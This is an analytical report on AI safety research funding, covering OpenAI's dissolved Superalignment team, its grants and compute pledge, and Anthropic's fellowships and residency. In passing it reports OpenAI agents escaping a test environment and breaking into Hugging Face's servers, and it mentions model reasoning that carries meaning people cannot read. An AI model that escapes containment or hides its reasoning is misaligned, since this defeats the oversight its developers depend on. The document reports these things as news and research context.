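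For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open-weight model, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU per attempt. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that they closed, so raising a model from 40% to 70% would score 50%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent can't do well by solving only the easy half of a problem. An agent that scores 64% on one benchmark and 4% on another has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%.

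On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in Petri audits. The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience for up to eight hours each to propose their own methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favors lucky results.

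The agents had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check for this was loose. A method failed only if it caused a drop too large to be chance, and because the tests were small, that meant a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The model became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten of the main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten experiments.

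The team also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, which is closer to what Anthropic will eventually need. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for Petri, the same test used to produce these scores. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate test that the agents never trained against.

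These agents could test an idea against a benchmark and see at once whether it had worked, but a researcher choosing what to study next has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make that choice. Hasan Baig was the fellow, and Hailey Joren and Joe Benton were on Anthropic's staff. They took 93 proposals that people had presented in the Fellows Program, used Claude to identify the question each addressed, and had it write new proposals for the same questions. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again.

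Before discussion, the experts preferred the same proposal as another pair of researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only the judgments they felt strongly about after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only clear differences in score raised it to 77%, which left 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, and almost every model was within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

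The two August papers seem to conflict, since Chen and colleagues also found that agents did no better when they began from an expert's idea than when they chose their own. But poor judgment mattered less for their agents, because a bad idea took up only half an hour on one GPU and they could try another 150, while a fellow with four months has time to try perhaps one or two.

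## What happened after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team began to break up in April 2024, around the time OpenAI notified the Fast Grants winners. On April 12, Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, relayed the news that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he made the grants happen. Five weeks later, OpenAI had dissolved the team.

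### April and May 2024

Citing a source, Woo and Palazzolo originally reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what. Izmailov was researching reasoning by then but had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had fired him for sharing a memo with the board about the company's security practices, after questioning him about his team's "loyalty to the company," according to Hashim's *Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he was fired in April 2024*. Both accounts may be partly true.

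Ilya Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday, May 14, and Jan Leike posted "I resigned" within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Some later articles dated Leike's resignation to Friday, apparently because he posted again that day to explain it. In the Friday post, which appears in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024), Leike wrote that his last day had been the day before, Thursday.

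The two leaders left on very different terms. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and praised the executives who remained. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with those executives about the company's core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point," Fortune (2024) reported. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

In November 2023, Sutskever voted as a member of OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said that Sutskever never returned to work and had no part in directing the team after Thanksgiving. If they are right, one of the team's two leaders was already absent when OpenAI announced the Fast Grants on December 14.

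OpenAI confirmed on May 17 that it no longer had a Superalignment team. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun "weeks ago." According to Kahn, OpenAI told the 25 or so remaining members after Leike's resignation that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts can be true, in which case OpenAI was already breaking up the team at about the time it notified the winning applicants.

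Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, and like OpenAI, they argued that safety work does more good there than in a separate group. Critics replied that only a dedicated team can be sure of resources and a voice in decisions. The Superalignment team fits the critics' argument poorly, because it was a dedicated team co-led by a cofounder and still complained of being short of resources.

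Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do." In a longer reply, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also described an approach built on a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future, more powerful ones safe. The Fast Grants paid for research on those future models, so if Kahn was right, the grantees' work would have mattered less to OpenAI even if nobody had resigned.

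### Whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge

OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. The team worked from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more GPUs between reviews could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and another said it had existed from the start.

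In an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post about the investigation.

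OpenAI never announced the schedule that would determine whether 1% or 2% broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the team was never told how the company would calculate the 20%. The source gave three possibilities, which the table compares with what the team reportedly received.

| Possible schedule | Due in the first year | What 1% to 2% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20% | 5% to 10% of the amount due |
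| 5% every year for four years | 5% | 20% to 40% of the amount due |
| 1% or 2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1% or 2% | roughly the amount due |

The calculation assumes that OpenAI's total compute stayed at its July 2023 level. If the total had doubled, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 total, and the team would have received twice the share shown in the last column.

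On the schedule most favorable to OpenAI, the company was not yet behind on its compute commitment when it disbanded the team after ten months. It could also have given the rest of the compute to other alignment researchers, since Leike had always said it was for the problem and not necessarily for his team. But if OpenAI had planned to provide the compute later, it could have told Leike to wait. Instead, according to *The New Yorker*, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

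Most of this evidence is anonymous. Some of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs, and others their shares, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and was removing it. But Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," and two sets of journalists heard much the same story two years apart. The team very probably received far less compute than its members had reason to expect.

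### What became of the grants

OpenAI seems to have paid the grants it had promised, even after it dissolved the team. The University of Virginia announced Yu Meng's $200,000 award in September 2024, four months after the dissolution. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $7.6 million in grants for that year, and Li and Sanjeev Arora acknowledged their Fast Grant in a 2025 paper. This evidence is not conclusive, because a university may announce an award long after the money arrives, and the nonprofit's total covers all of 2024, including the months before the team broke up. Most of the 50 awards have no public record of payment.

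The Fast Grants were a much easier promise to keep than the compute pledge. *The New Yorker* estimated that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, so the entire Fast Grants budget came to less than 1% of it, and Eric Schmidt was paying part of that budget. Grants to outside researchers also didn't take GPUs away from OpenAI's product teams, whereas the Superalignment team competed with other groups at the company for chips.

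It is unclear whether the office hours and the Slack group continued after May 2024, or whether OpenAI extended the student fellowship beyond its first year. OpenAI may have renewed some awards privately. But when it announced its Safety Fellowship in 2026, it called the program a new pilot and did not mention the Fast Grants. This suggests that the student fellowship was no longer running.

A student whose fellowship began on May 1, 2024 would have had to send the first quarterly progress email around August 1, about eleven weeks after OpenAI disbanded the team that had chosen the project. By late August, more of the people who might have read it had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed eight further departures, including Collin Burns, who had presented the weak-to-strong results, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on them. Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and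 Sutskever had also left, so OpenAI had lost seven of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, which it had offered newcomers as a starting point.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that only about 16 remained of the about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of human-level or more capable AI. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, though he said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This is one critic's count, and it includes people outside the Superalignment team. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, which doesn't contradict the count.

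Once a university has a company's money and a signed agreement, the research can continue even if the team that made the grant is dissolved. Advice is harder to sustain because someone has to keep giving it, and a researcher who has just moved to another team has little reason to hold office hours for the old one. Renewal is harder still, because someone at the company has to read the first year's results, decide whether they were good, and argue for a new budget against people who want the money for something else. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. A second round of grants would also have needed an advocate, and the obvious candidates had left.

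The departures are only a partial explanation, because OpenAI still employed alignment researchers who could have taken over the grantees. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an Alignment team and a larger Safety Systems group, with published work on monitoring how models reason and on training them to admit misbehavior. But it lists no public alignment agenda and "no named successor to Superalignment." In 2023, OpenAI had used its call for proposals to tell newcomers which problems it most wanted them to work on. A student finishing a fellowship in the spring of 2025 would have had a harder time finding that out.

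The grantees had one advantage over fellows in a more closely supervised program, because OpenAI had never given them mentors whose departure could disrupt their work. In Anthropic's program, a fellow whose mentor resigned in the sixth week would lose the person who had proposed the project, with ten or eleven weeks left to finish it. A professor with a Fast Grant might hardly have noticed that the team was gone, though a newcomer working alone had more to lose.

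OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. It disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The Next Web describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, which conflicts with Arb Research's account. Even if it was the successor, it started about five months after the Superalignment team ended, so it could not have looked after the grantees in their first summer.

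### Funding through a government institute

OpenAI's first idea may have been to fund outsiders. *The New Yorker* reported that Altman had talked about endowing a prize before he decided on an in-house team in the spring of 2023. In early 2026, the company returned to funding outsiders by giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a grant program run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

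The institute had started the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of funders that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and Schmidt Sciences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million. That was almost half of the £12 million the institute raised in its second funding round, and about a fifth of the new £27 million total.

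The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of applications, compared with 1.9% for the Fast Grants. Budget partly explains the difference, but the procedure also differed. Institute staff judged every application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. This help, which Fast Grants applicants did not get, probably benefits newcomers most.

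Several of the winners had long careers in other fields, like the newcomers OpenAI was looking for in 2023. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behavior when people know different things. They and their colleagues plan to apply this to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or deliberately forget about its users. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Current optimizers find good solutions, but nobody can predict which one. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers might predict the outcome of training and steer it away from undesirable solutions.

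OpenAI can't take much credit for attracting these people. The institute announced OpenAI as a new partner on the same day it announced the 60 winners, so the winners had applied to a program that other funders had launched. OpenAI's money made the program larger.

The arrangement also avoids the main weakness of the Fast Grants. If OpenAI's safety staff resign or the company reorganizes them again, grantees will still have a contact, because the institute's employees can read progress reports and run the next round, which they planned to open in summer 2026. The grantees depend instead on the British government, which can also change its priorities.

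### The Safety Fellowship and its first cohort

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on social media on April 6, 2026, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published its investigation. Farrow and Marantz reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could end humanity, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing."

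Farrow drew attention to the timing of the fellowship announcement, and The Next Web mentioned it in the subtitle of its article. OpenAI must have planned the fellowship before that morning, because it already had office space for the fellows in Berkeley, an application form and a schedule running into February 2027. But the journalists had interviewed Altman and put their findings to the company, so OpenAI knew an article was coming. It could have chosen the announcement date accordingly, though no public evidence establishes whether it did.

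*OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) presented the fellowship as an expansion of OpenAI's safety efforts "beyond its walls" at a time when AI companies faced more scrutiny. The Next Web was more skeptical and pointed out that the program sends safety questions to outsiders "at arm's length" and does not restore the teams OpenAI had closed.

The skeptics are right that fellows without internal access, however many there are, could not replace employees in studying OpenAI's unreleased models. But as a way to bring people into the field, the fellowship should be judged by whether the fellows become good alignment researchers.

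The fellowship program began on September 14, 2026. By early December, more than halfway through, OpenAI did not appear to have published the fellows' names, their number or their projects. Only the list of topics the company asked for is public. This may be because the fellows don't have to produce anything until the end, but the UK AI Security Institute published a full list of its grantees when it announced them. Without a similar list from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether the company chose newcomers or people already working on AI safety.

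Less than four weeks after the fellows started, OpenAI had another public dispute with its safety staff. On October 9 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

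The researchers disputed the company's account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. As with Aschenbrenner in 2024, the company described a breach of confidentiality and the researchers described a disagreement about safety, and outsiders have too little information to tell which account is right.

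OpenAI hasn't said who mentors its fellows, so it is unclear whether any of the three researchers did. MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll* lists Korbak as a mentor from OpenAI in the separate MATS program, so he did supervise newcomers there. The researchers also wrote that they feared the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety. If so, the fellows might notice it even if they kept their mentors, because employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed over what they told an outside organization may be more careful about what they tell an outside fellow.

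## How fellowships lead to jobs at the companies that fund them

OpenAI wants its Safety Fellowship to "develop the next generation of talent," but it did not mention jobs at the company when it announced the program. Anthropic has discussed jobs since its first call in 2024, when it looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, "including after the Fellowship," at Anthropic or elsewhere. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic."

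This wording is in a list of qualities that make someone a good fit, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of them, so a student who plans to return to a university can still apply. But a mentor choosing between two equally good applicants now has a stated reason to prefer the one who might stay.

### A job trial that lasts four months

Anthropic gave the clearest account of how its fellowship works as recruitment in an undated advertisement for a program lead. It wrote that the lead would help build "one of the premier pipelines for AI safety research and talent development." The lead collects project ideas from Anthropic's researchers, gets feedback on them, helps choose the best, and matches each with a fellow, so the company tries fellows out on work it wants done.

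During the fellowship, a mentor watches the fellow do research for 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that comes to 680 hours, about 190 times as long as the interviews that one applicant described in September 2025. Like an interviewer, the mentor can see whether the fellow writes correct code, but can also see whether they get suspicious when a result looks too good and how long they persist with an idea that isn't working. The fellow learns the team's methods and finds out whether they like the work, so former fellows need less training when they are hired and are less likely to quit in the first few months.

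The version of the program that Anthropic described in the advertisement also had a formal checkpoint. Fellows started with about two months and could stay for another four, depending on their progress and performance. The lead had to design the criteria for extending them. The 2026 cohorts get four months from the start, with a possible extension.

Towards the end of the fellowship, the program lead works with Anthropic's recruiters to place successful fellows in full-time jobs, at Anthropic or at other safety organizations. The mentor's opinion probably counts for a lot, because the mentor is a colleague of the people making the decision and may have to work with the new hire. A professor's reference, by contrast, comes from a stranger who may praise every student.

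A four-month fellowship can help newcomers get hired. A company that has only a résumé and a few hours of interviews will tend to hire people with a record in the field, because a bad hire is expensive. The fellowship gives the company better evidence, but the fellow takes on some of the risk by leaving a job or interrupting a degree with no promise of an offer.

According to the Anthropic advertisement, the fellowship and similar programs had recently produced most of the new hires on the company's Alignment Science team and most of the team's papers. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, so a researcher in India or Brazil could in principle get a visa for a permanent job on the team but not for the trial fellowship that is the usual way in.

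In Anthropic's latest call for fellows, Jan Leike, a potential mentor, describes the fellowship as "an exceptional opportunity to join AI safety research." In 2023 he was trying to bring newcomers into the field with OpenAI's money. Fellows he trains now may end up working for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic wrote in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. By the autumn, it reported hires instead of offers, writing that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

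The second figure is the conversion rate, the share of participants whom the company later hired. It covers more cohorts than the first figure, so the ratio of the two, almost nine in ten, isn't a reliable estimate of how many fellows accept their offers. Some of the later fellows may also have had offers they hadn't yet taken up, and the rate of offers may have changed.

Anthropic doesn't give a rate for each cohort. It planned the first one for 10 to 15 people, so "over 40%" would mean only five to seven offers. One more or one fewer would change the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the first cohort's rate couldn't predict much about later cohorts.

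The later figure is based on more people. Anthropic has hired more than 70 fellows if all of the 200 or more belonged to past cohorts, or more than 56 if 40 were still in the program. Either number is well above the 30 or so people Leike had expected on the whole Superalignment team by the end of 2023. Anthropic has spent $115,000 to $127,000 per fellow in stipend and research money, or roughly $330,000 to $360,000 for each person hired, not counting mentors' time. That money also supported the fellows' research and helped train those who went elsewhere.

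### Hires who would have come anyway

Hiring a large share of its fellows is good for a company's recruiting, but it doesn't show that the program brought anyone into alignment, because those fellows might have entered the field without it.

In a hypothetical example, a company funds two fellowship cohorts of 20 people each and hires eight people from each cohort. Cohort A consists of doctoral students who already work on AI safety, and cohort B consists of physicists and software engineers.

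| | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by the company | 8 | 8 |
| Conversion rate | 40% | 40% |
| Working on alignment elsewhere | 10 | 5 |
| Total working on alignment afterwards | 18 | 13 |
| Would have worked on alignment without the program | 17 | 3 |
| Added by the program | 18 − 17 = 1 | 13 − 3 = 10 |

Cohort B added ten times as many people to the field as cohort A, but cohort A looks better on every number a company is likely to publish. For example, 90% of cohort A's members end up in the field, compared with 65% of cohort B's. If the company had hired four people from cohort B instead of eight, and the other four had taken alignment jobs at nonprofits, the conversion rate would drop to 20%, even though the program would still have added ten people.

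Real cases are more complicated than this. Someone who would have moved into alignment two years later still adds two years of work, which is a lot if Leike was right in 2023 that the important research had to happen within about two years. If the company would have filled the same eight jobs anyway, the fellows displaced eight other candidates. If three of those candidates leave the field as a result, cohort B's contribution falls from ten to seven.

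Anthropic's program probably falls between the two cohorts. It has taken people from physics and mathematics, but also Michael Hanna, who had already published on circuits inside language models. Its criteria push it toward cohort A, because people who are excited to move into safety research and interested in a job at Anthropic are more likely than most to enter the field without a fellowship. If half of the people it hired would have gone into alignment anyway, the cost per hire who would not have done so doubles to between $660,000 and $720,000.

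Anthropic could estimate the fellowship's effect much better by tracking the finalists it turned down, many of whom must have been nearly as good as the people it accepted. If most of those finalists were working on alignment two years later, the fellowship would have had little to do with fellows doing the same.

### Where the Fast Grants winners went

A grant doesn't work as a job trial in this way. Recipients of OpenAI's grants stayed at their universities, and the company saw their work mainly through quarterly emails and a shared Slack group. Nobody there had to spend an hour a week assessing their ability. At least one recipient still went on to work at OpenAI.

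Xiangyu Qi was a doctoral student at Princeton when he received a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI. MATS now lists him as a researcher at OpenAI, where he works on making language models robust. It also lists him in its OpenAI Safety Team stream, in which OpenAI staff mentor newcomers. OpenAI might well have hired him without the grant, since he had already published on breaking safety training and went on to share an award at ICLR.

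His coauthor Ashwinee Panda took a different route. Panda's *CV* (2026) lists a $200,000 Fast Grant for the work on shallow alignment and names Panda as principal investigator, the person responsible for the project. The grant was larger than the $150,000 student fellowship, although Panda received it while a doctoral student at Princeton, according to *Ashwinee Panda*. Panda then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland and, from 2025, a staff research scientist at Together AI, which provides computing for open-weight models.

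Panda also won three grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2025, worth $838,000 in total, more than four times the Fast Grant. One funds research on encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning carries meaning that people can't read. The other two fund work on better training datasets and more efficient reasoning, which would be useful to almost any AI developer. Panda describes the Maryland position as work on pretraining. Whether Panda counts as a newcomer who stayed in alignment depends on the definition used.

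*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* acknowledges the Fast Grants, though its first author, Zhiqing Sun, may not have held the award personally. Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024, according to IQ.wiki. The Superalignment team no longer existed by then, and Sun worked on products, including ChatGPT agent. Sun defended a doctoral thesis on alignment in February 2025, while already working at OpenAI on making AI systems more capable, and moved to Meta's superintelligence lab that July. IQ.wiki is a weak source for the exact dates, but the case shows why counting the recipients a sponsor hires isn't enough to measure recruitment into alignment.

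The professors had less reason to change jobs. Zhiyuan Li already worked at TTIC when it announced the grant that Li shared with Sanjeev Arora, who has been at Princeton since 1994. The Schmidt Sciences page *Sanjeev Arora* lists Arora among the researchers the organization now funds to study trustworthy AI. Eric Schmidt helped pay for the Fast Grants and cofounded Schmidt Sciences, so one of the original sponsors is supporting Arora's work again, while OpenAI has no comparable program for professors.

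In these few cases, whether recipients went to work for the company that funded them depended more on career stage than on the type of award. Doctoral students have to find a job within a few years whoever funds them, and AI companies can offer them the most. A grant to a professor can draw a whole laboratory's attention to alignment without anyone changing employer.

### The Anthropic Residency

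Anthropic is now trying fixed-term positions for people like Arora. It invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to apply for the latest round of the Anthropic Residency by November 22, 2026. Residents choose a term of six weeks, three months or six months. At the advertised rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, a six-week term pays about $40,000 to $58,000.

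Residents don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic gives them time for self-study, a mentor and a compute budget, and has them work on problems its researchers outline. Anthropic says it wants senior people because research increasingly depends on the ability to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing." Leike considered this the most important skill in 2023.

It is uncertain how well experienced scientists' skill at choosing experiments carries over to alignment. A physicist with 20 years of experience knows which physics experiments are worth running because they have seen hundreds fail, and six weeks is too short to gain that experience in alignment. In Anthropic's TASTE study, even experienced safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better. Residents may learn what a good alignment question looks like faster than junior fellows do, but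 Anthropic will need results from the first few rounds to find out.

Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere." It warns applicants that most of its full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco. A professor can do a short residency over a summer and then return to their university, which makes it easier to try than a four-month fellowship. But a professor who takes a full-time job afterwards has to give up their laboratory, and often tenure.

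Anthropic evidently used long placements to find staff before it called anyone a fellow. An undated Anthropic posting, *Resident*, offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of mentored research. According to a copy on the website of the investor Menlo Ventures, Anthropic wanted candidates who were open to staying on permanently if the placement went well for both sides.

### The dispute over working at AI companies

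Some funders of AI safety students want to keep them away from jobs at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, wants researchers who are free of financial conflicts of interest. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pays tuition for five years and a stipend of $40,000 a year, according to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*.

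Future of Life Institute fellows must agree to donate half of their gross pay every month, including half of any bonus or stock options, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The donations go to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept. The condition covers companies that are racing to build AI at or above human level and are "not pushing for strong binding AI regulation." The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. It makes no exception for safety teams, because it considers joining even those "a net negative for humanity."

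The condition takes a large share of a fellow's salary, but it doesn't bar them from taking the job. Someone earning $350,000 would give away $175,000 and still have more than four times the fellowship stipend before tax. They could also avoid the donations by waiting two years. If they don't wait, the terms set no end date for the donations.

The institute doesn't give reasons for its judgment in the terms, but the two tests it applies to companies suggest what they are. If the race is the danger, anyone who helps a company compete adds to the danger, whatever their job title. Safety research can help a company compete. RLHF came out of research on getting AI systems to do what people want, and it made chatbots pleasant enough for millions of people to use. A well-regarded safety team may also help a company persuade governments that it can be trusted without strict laws.

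People who favor joining can answer that the companies will build these systems anyway, and that someone competent should be there when they do. Outsiders can't test a model before its release or put a fix into the product. Anthropic says a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and that this became a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that could help with especially dangerous misuse. An academic could have published the same method and waited years for a company to adopt it. But this researcher was a fellow, not an employee, so a good connection to the company may be enough for some kinds of work.

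The Superalignment team is the obvious counterexample to the case for joining, since its members reportedly got only a small fraction of the compute they expected even though they worked inside OpenAI. A student deciding where to work would be right to take this seriously, but it is evidence mainly about one company. Several of the people who left continued doing alignment research at Anthropic, apparently with more support. Leike could also resign because he was an employee, and his resignation revealed something about OpenAI to the public that no professor could have found out.

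Another complaint is that the companies are draining researchers from universities and independent groups. Anthropic pays technical fellows at a rate of $200,200 a year, which is what a Buterin fellow gets over five years. Universities can't match that, and they even help advertise the fellowship, as USC Viterbi did to its engineering students in September 2026. When a professor leaves, future students also lose an advisor. Zhijing Jin, who won a Buterin fellowship in 2022, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and the Future of Life Institute lists 11 AI safety papers under Jin's lab. If researchers like Jin had all gone to Anthropic, someone else would have had to train their coauthors.

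Independent groups have a further reason to worry, because part of their job is to check the companies. METR, which investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, needs people who understand leading models well, and those are the people the companies most want to hire. A country's AI companies could end up with excellent safety teams while nobody outside the companies can tell whether those teams are doing their work.

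The companies can partly answer the criticism that their fellowships draw researchers away from universities. Anthropic aimed its first fellowship at people in the middle of technical careers, many of whom would have come from software companies instead. Its mentors have trained more than 200 newcomers in under two years, far more than any one academic laboratory could. Anthropic also says it has helped many of the fellows it didn't hire find full-time safety work at other organizations, though it doesn't say how many or where. But the Residency weakens this defense because it recruits professors by name.

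The arguments on both sides assume that it matters who takes the job. If Anthropic can fill a vacancy with someone just as good, a student's choice does little to slow the race or make Claude safer, though the university still loses a student who accepts. The choice has a larger effect when the student has rare skills, so the institute's condition matters most for the few graduates whom a company would struggle to replace.

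The Future of Life Institute is not taking new applicants in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and it hasn't said whether or when it will resume. That removes one source of money for students who want to stay independent. Grants can fill part of the gap while letting researchers stay where they are. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, is funding 60 projects with help from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a project grant ends after a fixed period, and a student who wants to remain at a university afterwards needs a permanent post there.

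## Whether company funding shapes what outside researchers study

Researchers who stay at a university are not fully independent of an AI company that funds their work. The company can influence what they study even if no one hides or falsifies a result. It names topics in its call for applications, chooses the winners, and decides how much outsiders can see of its models and data. Its staff may also propose the projects.

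### The topics OpenAI named in 2023 and 2026

In the Fast Grants announcement, OpenAI explained three research directions and listed several others. It named seven priority areas for its Safety Fellowship.

| Topic | Fast Grants, 2023 | Safety Fellowship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | main direction | not named |
| Interpretability | main direction | not named |
| Scalable oversight | main direction | not named, though oversight of AI agents is |
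| Honesty and faithful reasoning | listed briefly | not named |
| Robustness | listed briefly | priority |
| Evaluation | listed briefly | priority |
| Scalable safeguards | not named | priority |
| Ethics, privacy and severe misuse | not named | priorities |

The change suggests OpenAI's interest moved from AI much smarter than people toward the products it already sells. Weak-to-strong generalization matters most once people can no longer judge a model's answers, while a chatbot that leaks private data is a problem now. OpenAI had also dissolved the team that chose the 2023 topics.

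But the lists are more alike than their headline topics suggest, because both include robustness and evaluation. OpenAI ended the first list with "and more" and the second with "among others," so an interpretability researcher could have applied to either program. Until OpenAI publishes the fellows' projects, nobody can check whether the new priorities changed what it funds.

The fellowship is also only part of OpenAI's outside funding. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) gives February 19 as the date of OpenAI's grant to the British government's Alignment Project, less than seven weeks before the fellowship announcement. That fund supports work in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that AI developers are best placed to do research that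 needs leading models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders should explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap." So OpenAI may have moved its support for long-term theory to another program instead of dropping it.

Whether the shift is a loss depends on which risks worry you. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Adding ethics, privacy and misuse to the list is an improvement for people concerned about this gap, but a retreat for those who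 share Jan Leike's worries of 2023.

Strauss and colleagues found those papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so the percentages are rough. They counted papers by company staff, not by outsiders with company grants. They attribute the companies' focus partly to commercial incentives and partly to a sincere belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Either motive could lead to the same topics, so the topics alone can't show which one explains the companies' focus.

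It is also hard to tell how much the call changed what grantees studied. Three of the five known Fast Grants papers are about weak-to-strong generalization or a close variant, but two of those three were apparently under way before the money arrived. Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora are the clearest case of researchers who moved to OpenAI's topic, though they may have done so because the problem interested them.

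### Winners, mentors and access

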